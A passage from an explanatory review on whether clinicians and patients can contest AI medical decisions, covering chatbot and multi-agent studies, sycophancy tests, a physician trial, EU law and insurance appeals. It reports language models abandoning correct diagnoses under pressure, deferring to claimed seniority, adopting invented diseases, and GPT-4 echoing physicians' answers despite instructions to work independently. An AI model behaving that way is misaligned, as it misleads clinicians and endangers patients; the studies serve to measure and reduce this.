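| Median time to decide | 7 min 24 s | 8 min 30 s |
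| Median length of the conversation | 3 turns | 4 turns |

The number of correct decisions rose from 15 to 23 out of 24. The one person who was still wrong had mistaken the irregular heartbeat for a fault in the recording.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that people and the chatbot worked together effectively, both in confirming right predictions and in correcting wrong ones. However, anyone who simply agreed with the chatbot would have got both cases right. People switched to the chatbot's right answer eight of the nine times they started out wrong, a RAIR of 89%. Their RSR is unknown because the chatbot was never wrong, so the experiment shows that the chatbot could persuade people but didn't test whether they could resist it when they should.

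The scoring system has the same gap. It rates conversations from −3 (a breakdown) to +3 (a joint success), but gives no score if the chatbot rejects a correct prediction or leaves an error in place. Gemma left three of the network's six errors in place, so half of the errors would not be scored.

The scale also counts some conversations as successful contestation even though the person contested nothing. In five sessions, the participant was wrong, the network and the chatbot were right, and the participant gave in. This is a good outcome, but in these sessions the AI successfully challenged the human. Even in the eight sessions counted as human success against a wrong prediction, Gemma had already changed the prediction before the participant joined the discussion.

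A fairer test would include cases where the chatbot is wrong and record whether it changes its answer only in response to good objections. A language model that changes its answer whenever a user objects would seem easy to contest, but it would be useless as a check on the user's mistakes.

### Keeping disagreements visible

CHORAL, a system for psychiatric follow-up published in November 2026, shows clinicians where its own parts disagreed, which its designers hope will help clinicians find weak points. Koh, Kang and colleagues designed it after interviewing 12 psychiatrists, who said that the same change in behaviour can mean several different things (*CHORAL*, 2026). For example, a patient who has become less active may be depressed or sleeping badly.

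The system uses data from phones and wearable devices, such as activity, sleep and location, together with patients' answers to short questionnaires. It consists of several agents, which are copies of one language model with different instructions:

1. One agent summarises how the patient's behaviour has changed from that patient's usual pattern.
2. Four others assess the summary separately, for depression, anxiety, stress and sleep. None of them sees the others' assessments.
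3. Each of the four lists what it would need to know. It gets what it can from the patient's earlier data and leaves the rest as questions for the clinician.
4. A coordinating agent combines the four assessments into one.
5. The four agents review the result and can object, for instance that it plays down a concern about sleep. The coordinating agent revises it, for up to three rounds.

The clinician first sees a short summary, but can open the separate assessments, the objections, the evidence for and against them, and the changes that followed.

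Koh and colleagues used data from 74 college students to test how well the system predicted whether each student's depression, anxiety, stress and sleep would be in a high or low range two weeks later. They compared the system with a single-agent version, in which one language model did the whole assessment in one pass, and with a rule that assumed nothing would change.

| | No change | Single agent | CHORAL |
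| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 67.2% | 63.9% | 67.3% |
| Share of deteriorations predicted | 0% | 35% | 40% |
| Share of warnings that were right | – | 22% | 29% |

CHORAL was no more accurate overall than a rule that always predicts no change, though that rule would miss every deterioration. About seven in ten of CHORAL's warnings were false alarms, so clinicians would often have good reason to challenge them.

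For the main study, the researchers recruited 22 psychiatry clinicians, 14 residents and eight fully qualified psychiatrists. Each read reports on four students, two from CHORAL and two from the single-agent version, and rated the reports on a seven-point scale. The researchers chose one student who was getting worse, one who was recovering, one with persistently high symptoms and one with a mixed pattern.

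| Clinicians' rating of the support for | Single agent | CHORAL | Significant difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying alternative interpretations | 4.25 | 5.41 | Yes |
| Finding grounds to challenge the judgement | 4.45 | 5.07 | Yes |
| Telling what to rely on from what to verify | 4.61 | 5.11 | Yes |
| Appraising the patient with evidence | 4.75 | 5.20 | Yes |
| Tracing the judgement to its evidence | 5.20 | 5.55 | No |
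| Using the output as a clinical reference | 4.34 | 4.68 | No |
| Deciding which concerns come first | 4.95 | 5.02 | No |
| Amount and organisation of information | 4.70 | 4.50 | No |

The interviews suggest why. One clinician said that with the single-agent version they could see the final judgement but had to work out for themselves which part of the reasoning they disagreed with. Another said that CHORAL gave them "something concrete to challenge", such as an interpretation that was too strong for the evidence. A third went back to the patient data when two agents disagreed, to see which had better support. The heat maps in the X-ray experiments apparently did not prompt this kind of checking.

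But these are clinicians' reports of what the system helped them do. The researchers did not measure whether clinicians challenged the right judgements, or whether they made better predictions afterwards. They could have measured both, because the data included each student's symptoms two weeks later. If clinicians had made their own predictions before and after reading each report, the researchers could have calculated RAIR and RSR without planting errors, because CHORAL already makes many.

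The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of visible disagreement because, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, CHORAL looked up additional evidence, revised its conclusions and showed more information than the single-agent version. To test this effect, researchers could give all participants CHORAL's final report but show the agents' objections to only half of the participants.

Seeing the agents debate may also reassure clinicians more than it should. One clinician said they probably wouldn't read every exchange, but "just knowing that the final answer was checked from several angles" made them a little more comfortable. The agents all used the same language model, so they may share its mistakes. Koh and colleagues warn against treating agreement among the agents as independent confirmation.

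### Is an explanation enough to make a decision contestable?

Some researchers argue that explanations alone do not make a system contestable. In *Shaping Our Tools*, Mulligan argues that contestability has advantages over transparency and explainability, and that it would do more than current laws and professional standards to keep clinicians actively engaged with decision support. Heart2Mind's developers define a contestable system as one that is transparent, can be challenged throughout the decision process, and has safeguards that limit what the software does. They list four features: explanations suited to the user, built-in safeguards, a way to give feedback or corrections, and a way to override the output or pass it to someone else for review.

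| System | How a user can object | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychotherapy tool | Record a disagreement or add context | The objection goes on record |
| Heart2Mind | Discuss the prediction with a chatbot | The chatbot may revise its answer; the user makes the final decision |
| ConGaIT and Motion2Meaning | Choose one of three grounds | A language model writes a justification; the system logs the dispute |
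| CHORAL, as tested | None | Nothing, because the reports were written in advance |

CHORAL best illustrates why better grounds for a challenge are not enough if contesting an output means getting it reviewed or changed. Clinicians said that it gave them better grounds for a challenge, but they had no way to submit one in the study. ConGaIT has a detailed procedure for objections, but no clinician has used it in a published test.

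This part of the argument is close to true by definition. The more important claim is that a way to object leads to better decisions than explanations alone, and none of these systems has been used to test it. A test would need to compare clinicians who can see an explanation and override the output with clinicians who can also send an objection back. If the second group made no fewer mistakes, the extra procedure would still record who objected and why, but it would not have made patients safer.

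Clinicians still need faithful explanations even when they can contest a system's output. In ConGaIT, a separate language model writes the justification, so a clinician who refutes it may not address what led the neural network to its prediction. Objecting to the input, for example because a sensor slipped, doesn't have this problem.

Time is another obstacle. Heart2Mind's participants typically needed seven or eight minutes for one prediction, which could take up much of a short appointment. The clinicians who tried CHORAL saw more use for it before a visit than during one, and they didn't want to read the agents' whole discussion. One asked to see only "where they disagreed, what changed, and what is still unresolved".

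## What happens when a clinician and a language model disagree and argue?

A clinician can contest a chatbot's answer just by replying to it, and the model may change its answer within seconds. But replying improves the answer only if the model revises it when the objection is correct and keeps it when the objection is mistaken.

| | Model gives way | Model holds firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model wrong, objection correct | Error corrected | Error remains |
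| Model right, objection mistaken | Right answer lost | Right answer kept |

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A doctor challenges 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 16 of the 80 right ones.

| Model | Correct objections accepted | Mistaken objections accepted | Right answers at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always gives way | 12 of 12 | 16 of 16 | 80 + 12 − 16 = 76 |
| Never gives way | 0 of 12 | 0 of 16 | 80 |
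| Usually tells them apart | 9 of 12 | 4 of 16 | 80 + 9 − 4 = 85 |

The first model switches to the doctor's opinion whenever the doctor challenges its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. The doctor could get the same result by overriding it. Arguing with this model raises accuracy only if the doctor makes more correct objections than mistaken ones.

A good test therefore needs both correct and mistaken objections. Many tests use only mistaken ones because researchers designed the tests to measure sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when this makes their answers less accurate.

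### Tests with correct and mistaken objections

In an early test, *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) put mathematical and medical questions to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then rebutted the answers. The models changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%.

The researchers add these together and report sycophancy in 58% of cases. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different test, rightly objects that this gives a justified correction the same label as giving in to pressure. The two percentages also don't measure how well the models distinguished good objections from bad ones, because both are shares of all cases and so depend on how often the models were initially wrong.

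In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which were then the free versions of two popular chatbots. Each model read a case and ranked five possible diagnoses. Another language model, playing the patient, then insisted three times on a diagnosis without adding any clinical facts. The patient's diagnosis could be right, wrong but similar to the right one, unrelated to the case, or invented.

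When challenged with a similar but wrong diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 dropped 21% of its right answers on cases from medical exams, GPT-5.6 Luna dropped 30%, and Gemma 3 27B, an open model, dropped 82%. Gemma also adopted an invented disease as its leading diagnosis in half of conversations, while GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

The experiment also shows how two of the models responded when the patient was right. Claude Sonnet 5 began with a wrong diagnosis in 39.7% of the exam conversations. It switched to the right one in 6.7% of all the exam conversations, so it corrected about 17% of its errors (6.7 ÷ 39.7). By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, corrected 73% of its errors.

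| Model | Errors corrected when the patient was right | Right diagnoses lost when the patient was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 17% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 73% | 79% |

Claude tended to keep its answer when challenged and Llama tended to change it, but neither distinguished well between correct and mistaken objections. At these rates, arguing with either model would raise accuracy only if correct objections outnumbered mistaken ones, as with a model that accepts every objection.

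This comparison is somewhat harsh on the models. A right diagnosis counts as lost even if the model moved to a third diagnosis instead of the patient's. Eight of the nine models adopted the patient's diagnosis more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The mistaken objections in the table were also the most plausible kind. The researchers had turned off the models' reasoning modes, and their automatic matching of disease names may have marked some acceptable answers as wrong. A model given no new evidence also has little reason to change its diagnosis, even if the patient is right.

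Expressing doubt had a larger effect than most of the arguments. When the patient said only that something felt wrong, without naming a disease, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its leading diagnosis in 48% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 63%. After neutral questions about practical matters, they did so in 8% and 20%. A doctor who checks an answer by asking "Are you sure?" therefore learns little when the model changes it.

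An earlier test suggests that some models give up right answers more readily than wrong ones. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to answer research questions with "yes", "no" or "maybe", then pushed back four times, moving from mild confusion to open scepticism. GPT-5 abandoned 88% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one, and it still abandoned most of both.

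Kim and colleagues interpret this as misplaced confidence in wrong answers. Another possibility is that the models often answered "maybe" and kept that answer, as the researchers observed in OpenAI's models. "Maybe" is hard to argue against and counts as wrong whenever the correct answer is "yes" or "no".

When challenged on open-ended diagnostic cases, Google's Gemini models kept at least 81% of their first diagnoses, while the two Claude models kept 16% or less. These figures don't show which models a doctor should prefer, because they include wrong diagnoses as well as right ones. The ranking also changed with a newer Claude model, which was the steadiest of the nine that Manoranjan and colleagues tested.

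### Do models give way to doctors more easily?

Clinicians often mention their profession when they use a chatbot. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, tested how this affects models' answers in 1.2 million trials with five open models and 500 health questions. In half of the trials, the model answered first and the user then contradicted it with a false claim. Models abandoned a right answer for the false claim in 9.0% of cases when the user said they were a physician, 8.2% for a medical student, 5.8% for a nurse and 5.1% for a layperson.

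Giving more weight to a physician is reasonable if physicians' objections are more often correct. In this experiment every objection was false, so the results show only the downside of deference.

Models gave way to 5.7% of challenges that cited fake guidelines, compared with 8.7% of those that cited nothing. But when the false claim was in the user's first question, fake guidelines made models more likely to accept it. Ping and colleagues suggest that a model examines the evidence more closely once it has answered the question. Fanous and colleagues found the opposite for challenges, with rebuttals that included a citation doing the most harm to right answers, so it isn't clear how models generally respond to citations.

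Giving the model the verified answer in advance reduced the share of correct answers it abandoned only slightly, from 7.8% to 6.3%. A hospital that connects a chatbot to reliable guidelines therefore can't assume the chatbot will stick to them when a doctor disagrees.

These rates are far lower than those in the simulated patient conversations, perhaps partly because the user objected once instead of three times. The questions also came from public health websites and had settled answers, whereas a difficult case leaves more room for doubt.

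Stronger pressure had a much larger effect on GPT-4o, an older model. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) challenged its correct answers to medical questions in four ways, with three rounds of each.

| Type of pressure | Right answers abandoned by the third round |
| --- | --- |
| Repeated requests to check the answer | 16% |
| A claim that another answer would be safer for the patient | 58% |
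| A plausible but false physiological argument | 63% |
| Disagreement from a "Chief of Medicine" | 96% |

The senior title was far more effective than the false argument at changing GPT-4o's answers, even though the argument offered at least some reason to reconsider. This is worrying for hospitals, where a junior doctor might hope to use the software's answer to challenge a mistaken superior. How current models would behave is less clear, since Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 already did much better than GPT-4o in the same test.

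### Pressure from a group, and the failure in psychiatry

Colleagues can also influence a model without arguing. *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment* (*BMC Psychiatry*, 2025) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people often agreed with a group that was obviously wrong. The researchers tested only GPT-4o, in September 2024.

Researchers gave GPT-4o three multiple-choice tasks chosen to represent increasing diagnostic uncertainty. It had to pick the circle most similar to a target, identify a brain tumour on a scan, and judge from a child's drawing of a house whether the child had depression, ADHD or typical development. It saw no other answers, five wrong answers from supposed peers, or a mixture of right and wrong ones. For the drawings, the peers were described as psychiatrists. The researchers ran each combination ten times, in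 a new chat each time.

| Task | Right with no peer answers | Right with mixed peer answers | Right with five wrong peer answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circles | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Brain tumour | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Child's drawing | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The researchers conclude that conformity increases with diagnostic uncertainty. The complete failure on the drawings is striking, especially because it also happened when some peers were right. But the other results support the conclusion only weakly. The difference between five and four right answers could easily be chance, and GPT-4o did better on the tumour than on the circles when peer answers were mixed. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on one psychiatric task, which differs from the other two in more than its uncertainty.

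The correct reading of each drawing rested on expert consensus, whereas a pathologist can confirm a tumour. If five psychiatrists disagree with the official reading, that is some evidence against it, and changing one's mind might be reasonable. The researchers acknowledge that expert consensus may partly create the diagnosis in such cases. A stronger test would use psychiatric cases with a well-established diagnosis and include groups of peers who are right when the model is wrong.

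### Can training make a model hold firm without making it stubborn?

Xiao and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training small models on conversations in which DeepSeek-R1 kept the right answer under pressure. They then tested whether models would correct a wrong answer when given valid clinical evidence against it. The table compares their method, R-FT, with two earlier ones.

| Training method | Right answers kept under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after valid evidence | Overall score |
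| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DuET-PD | 11% | 98% | 36% |
| PBT | 61% | 78% | 68% |
| R-FT | 99.8% | 60% | 90% |

Before any of this training, the small Llama model kept less than 2% of its right answers, so R-FT solved the problem of the model abandoning them. The drawback was that the trained model rejected valid evidence in about 40% of the cases where it was wrong.

R-FT has the best overall score partly because most of the models' first answers were right, which rewards holding firm. In practice, what matters is the share of right answers among those that doctors challenge, and doctors don't challenge answers at random. On these figures, PBT would do better than R-FT if more than about two thirds of a doctor's objections were correct. (This is a rough estimate, since it assumes that the doctor's objections would be as persuasive as the researchers' ones.)

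Researchers are starting to score how well models balance giving in and holding firm. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives its top mark for resisting sycophancy to a model that neither gives in nor becomes "unhelpfully rigid". But the model must also explain why it still disagrees to earn that mark, so it is unclear how to score a model that accepts a correct objection.

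### A trial with real clinicians

In all of these tests, the objections came from scripts or other language models. A script repeats its objection regardless of the reply, and it usually adds no new facts. A clinician can point to a finding the model missed, ask for its reasons, or be persuaded.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues studied 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, who worked with a version of GPT-4 customised through detailed instructions rather than retraining. The model was supposed to analyse the case independently, then show a table of where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis. The physician could then discuss the case with it before giving a final answer.

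The researchers randomly assigned sessions of up to five physicians to one of two orders:

- AI as first opinion (27 physicians, 108 completed cases): the physician saw GPT-4's analysis before answering.
- AI as second opinion (43 physicians, 146 completed cases): the physician answered using ordinary resources such as Google or medical references, then pasted the case and those answers into the chat.

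Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Other physicians, who did not know where the answers came from, scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) |

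Both groups did significantly better than physicians without AI, but neither did better than GPT-4 alone. The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's first answers, so part of that group's gain may have come from looking at the case twice.

The order did not significantly affect the overall score (3.0 points in favour of AI first, 95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), just as it had little effect on final accuracy in the skin experiment. The first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026), the parts that matter most to a patient, but this was one of several secondary comparisons. After physicians in the second-opinion group consulted GPT-4, their scores on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

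It is unclear how much the discussion contributed, because no group saw GPT-4's answers without the table and the invitation to discuss them. Fourteen of the 43 physicians in the second-opinion group wrote nothing beyond the required input, and all 14 still changed their answers. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design because an earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. But about a third of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one.

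### Was the second opinion independent?

GPT-4 was instructed to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's answers. After the trial, the researchers checked whether it had done so by comparing 29 cases from each group. In the second-opinion group, GPT-4's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When GPT-4 had not seen any physician's answers, its list included all three diagnoses from a physician who had worked on the same case 3% of the time. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

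This is good evidence that the physician's answers influenced GPT-4, even though the sample was small and covered only two of the six cases. It doesn't show that the influence made GPT-4 less accurate. GPT-4 listed five diagnoses, so it could have added the physician's three and still kept its own best one. The main harm is that when the table shows that the physician and GPT-4 listed the same disease, the physician may take this as confirmation from a second source, although GPT-4 may only have repeated the physician's answer.

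The researchers also describe a real dispute in which a physician objected to GPT-4's statement that a patient had a fever, because the case did not report one. GPT-4 agreed, noting that the patient felt feverish but had a temperature of only 99.6 °F. The objection was correct, so GPT-4 was right to agree. One example can't show whether it would also have agreed with a mistaken objection, and the trial did not count how many objections physicians made, how many were correct, or how GPT-4 responded to correct and incorrect ones.

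Doctors might keep the two opinions independent by writing down a diagnosis without showing it to the model, getting the model's answer from the case alone, and only then comparing the two. The trial did not test this order or its effect on later arguments. Software could enforce the order by withholding the doctor's answer until the model has finished, instead of relying on an instruction that GPT-4 did not reliably follow.

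## Can patients challenge a decision that AI influenced, and how often do they succeed?

Doctors can dispute or ignore an AI output they disagree with, but patients usually have to persuade someone else, such as a hospital or an insurer, to review the decision. No published study appears to have followed patients who contested an AI-assisted diagnosis, so their success rate is unknown. The closest figures come from appeals against health insurers.

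Patients have several formal ways to challenge a decision that AI influenced. Two come from the European Union's AI Act and its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The others existed long before AI.

| Route | Who can use it | Against what | What they can demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person who considers that a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects, based on certain high-risk AI systems | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
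| GDPR | The person whom the decision concerns | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Information about the logic and, in most permitted cases, a human review |
| Second opinion or complaint | Patients, under national or local rules | Any diagnosis or treatment | Usually their medical records, but not necessarily anything about the AI |
| US insurance appeal | An insured patient or someone acting for them | A refusal to cover care | The reasons for the refusal and a new decision |

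### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

*Article 86*, in the official text on the AI Act Service Desk, requires the deployer (the organisation that uses the AI system, such as a hospital) to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision when a patient asks. The deployer doesn't have to reconsider the decision, so a patient who spots a mistake in the explanation must contest the decision some other way.

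Article 86 also leaves out most diagnostic software. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) explains that AI in health care can count as high-risk either because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, as emergency triage is, or because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale, which falls under Annex I. Article 86 covers only Annex III. If a classifier labelled a patient's mole "melanoma", the patient would therefore probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86, even though the classifier is high-risk under the Act.

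Commentators sometimes miss this limit. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient asking why software classified a lung nodule as cancer, and presents the AI Act as a legal basis for the question. The Act would provide one only if the software also had an Annex III use.

Some tools fall under both annexes. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this in 2026, which the law firm Osborne Clarke summarises in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026). The draft places software that ranks emergency patients and tools that price health insurance in Annex III. It also includes a system that uses the way patients walk to sort them by stage of disease, because it infers health information from biometric data. Under this reading, a patient could ask for an explanation from a clinic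 that used a Parkinson's tool like ConGaIT, but not from one that used the mole classifier. There is no obvious reason why a patient with a possible melanoma should have the weaker right. The draft is not binding, and the final version may differ.

### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's duties through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

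| Duty | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Telling people that they are interacting with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A company that offers patients a medical chatbot must therefore already tell them that it is AI. This duty doesn't help a patient whose radiologist uses a classifier, because the patient never interacts with the classifier.

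The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed sections, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the right will have practical effect only from December 2027. If a patient asks for an explanation now, the hospital may refuse, and no court has yet ruled on such a refusal.

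Patients may also not know that AI influenced a decision. The Act will require deployers to tell people when an Annex III system helps make a decision about them, but that duty is one of those postponed.

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so a hospital could buy an unchanged triage tool in 2029 and the tool would still be exempt. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, which could affect public hospitals.

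Since 27 July 2026, consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This may make challenges easier for patients who can't afford to sue alone, but only where a duty already applies.

### When a clinician signs the decision

The GDPR offers a stronger remedy than the AI Act, but for fewer decisions. Article 22 generally protects people from decisions that a machine makes alone and that affect them significantly. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* explains that when the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's explicit consent, that person can ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use health data, which normally require explicit consent or a specific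 law that serves a substantial public interest.

The person is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic of the decision. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about credit scoring, that an organisation must explain how it actually used the person's data and cannot just hand over a complex formula. The court suggested that an organisation could meet this requirement by explaining how different data would have changed the result. This is also one of the more useful things to know when contesting a medical risk score.

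The GDPR's safeguards apply only to decisions made "solely" by automated means, so most clinical decisions fall outside them. A patient can use the safeguards if software alone decides that they may not see a heart specialist, but probably not if the software only recommends this and a doctor decides, even if the doctor nearly always agrees with it. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, because the human oversight that should protect patients may weaken their legal claim to an explanation.

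A signature alone may not be enough to show that a human made the decision. European data protection authorities have said that human involvement must be more than token, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice also held, in another credit case, that an automated score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A patient could make the same argument about a clinic that turns away everyone below a certain risk score. The argument would be much harder to make about a dermatologist who looked at the mole, read the classifier's output and agreed with it. The experiments show that doctors often follow wrong advice, but a doctor who considers that advice before accepting it has still made a decision.

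A Quebec law written specifically for health care has a similar gap. Health bodies must, on request, tell the person what information and main factors led to a decision, and let them present their case to someone who can review it. But this applies only to decisions "based exclusively on automated processing", a limit that *The Right to Explanation in AI* describes as a loophole of sorts.

Some GDPR rights apply no matter who made the decision. Patients can see the personal data in their records and have errors corrected. If the record of the patient with the 18% cardiovascular risk wrongly listed them as a smoker, they could have that corrected. The GDPR wouldn't require the doctor to rerun the model, but most doctors would probably agree to.

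Second opinions and complaints also work the same way with or without AI. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* points out that EU member states regulate most patients' rights, so both depend mainly on national law there. For the patient with the mole, a second dermatologist or a biopsy would be far more useful than an explanation of the classifier. But the second doctor may use the same software or read its output in the notes, and then the two opinions are not fully independent.

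### The moral case for a right to contest

Ploug and Holm think that patients should have a right to contest AI medical decisions whatever current law provides. They set four conditions for such a right:

- It must rest on moral values.
- It must be effective in protecting patients.
- It must be proportionate to the costs it could impose on others.
- It must apply a more general right to contest medical decisions.

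The last condition makes the proposal less radical than it sounds. A patient can already dispute a doctor's diagnosis, and shouldn't lose that option because the doctor used software. Disputing a decision that AI influenced, however, takes different information. A patient who suspects a doctor overlooked a symptom can say so, but can't object to a classifier's training data without knowing what the data included.

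The third condition limits the right, because every review takes time from other patients. Suppose a hospital makes 10,000 AI-assisted diagnoses a year, patients contest 2% of them, and each review takes a clinician an hour, for a total of 200 hours. If 5% of the reviews find an error, the hospital corrects ten diagnoses, or one for every 20 hours of review. That time would be well spent on missed cancers, but probably not on harmless rashes. A hospital could save time by offering everyone a quick check of the input data and reserving a full investigation of bias for patients with specific grounds.

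One objection to a separate right to contest AI-influenced decisions is that patients can already get a second opinion. This is convincing for a diagnosis that a test can settle, but weaker for a treatment recommendation, where two doctors may reasonably disagree and the patient may never learn who was right. A second opinion also corrects only one case, whereas a successful objection to biased training data could help everyone the software assesses.

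People also disagree about whether contesting a decision requires an explanation of the algorithm. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments on both sides, including the claim that people can contest a decision only if they know how it was made. That claim seems too strong, because a biopsy can show that a mole is harmless even if nobody knows why the classifier called it melanoma. An explanation matters more when the complaint is about how the decision was made, for instance that the software used the wrong patient's data.

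In practice, the right might mostly benefit confident, educated patients. Ankolekar reports that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding and using health information. Training staff to help patients, as Ankolekar suggests, would make the right fairer but more expensive.

Research from outside medicine suggests that help with challenging a decision matters. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. Participants wanted someone to help them understand the decision, support in challenging it, and clarity about who was responsible. Patients may need even more support, since they may be ill or frightened. The interviews don't show whether such support would make their challenges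 more successful.

### How often do insurance appeals succeed?

Insurers' coverage decisions determine who pays for care, not what a doctor recommends, so they are not strictly clinical decision support. But a refusal can stop a patient from getting treatment, and insurers have to record appeals. In the United States, a patient can usually ask the insurer to reconsider and, if the insurer still refuses, take many disputes to an independent reviewer. The insurer must give reasons for the refusal, but these might not mention any software it used.

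The best-known figures are for Medicare Advantage, private health plans that the US government pays to cover people, mostly aged 65 or older. KFF found that in 2023 these plans fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

| What happened after a refusal | Share of all refusals |
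| --- | --- |
| Appealed and at least partly overturned | 9.6% |
| Appealed and upheld | 2.1% |
| Never appealed | 88.3% |

It is tempting to conclude that about 82% of refusals were wrong, but that figure describes only the small share that someone appealed. Suppose that every overturned refusal was wrong and every upheld one was right. Then:

error rate of all refusals = 9.6% + 88.3% × share of unappealed refusals that were wrong

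The appeals alone establish only that the error rate is between 9.6% (if none of the unappealed refusals was wrong) and 97.9% (if all of them were).

People don't appeal at random. A doctor is more likely to help with an appeal when the case is strong, which would make the overturn rate higher than the error rate across all refusals. But some of the sickest patients may have good cases and no energy to pursue them. A refusal may also be overturned because the doctor sent a missing document afterward, not because the refusal was a mistake.

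A random sample of refusals avoids the bias that comes from counting only those that patients appeal. In a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department examined a sample of refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. About 13% of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should have approved them. This is not the error rate for 2023, because the years differ, but it shows that the overturn rate on appeal can be far from the share of all refusals that are wrong. Even at 13%, wrong refusals would affect hundreds of thousands of patients in a year with 3.2 million refusals.

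Appeals are even rarer in plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF found that patients in these plans appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023, and insurers overturned 44% of the appealed refusals. Most of these claims were for care the patient had already received, so the two overturn rates are not directly comparable.

Neither set of figures separates decisions made with AI from those made without it. To estimate AI's effect, researchers would need to know which refusals involved an algorithm and compare them with refusals of similar requests where none was used. For diagnoses, a hospital would also have to record which patients objected, on what grounds, and what later tests found.

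### The lawsuits over algorithms

Patients have accused several US insurers of using algorithms to refuse necessary care. In *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, they allege that the insurer used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older people would need care after leaving hospital, then stopped paying for that care even when their doctors said they needed more. UnitedHealth has said that the tool guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions. *Barrows v. Humana* contains similar allegations.

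The patients suing UnitedHealth also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, because more than 90% of the refusals that people appealed were reversed. That inference is the mistake described above. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both numbers are right, the reversals cover about 0.18% of refusals and are almost no evidence of whether the rest were wrong.

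In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because Medicare law overrides them, but let the patients pursue claims that the company broke its contract and its duty of good faith. The judge also excused them from finishing the long Medicare appeals process before suing. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, patients allege that doctors used software to reject claims in bulk without opening the patients' files. Cigna has described the software as simple sorting technology, not AI. In March 2025 a judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed.

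These rulings decided which claims could go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes that the patients' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would be enough to support a legal claim. The rulings therefore did not determine whether either company's software wrongly refused care.

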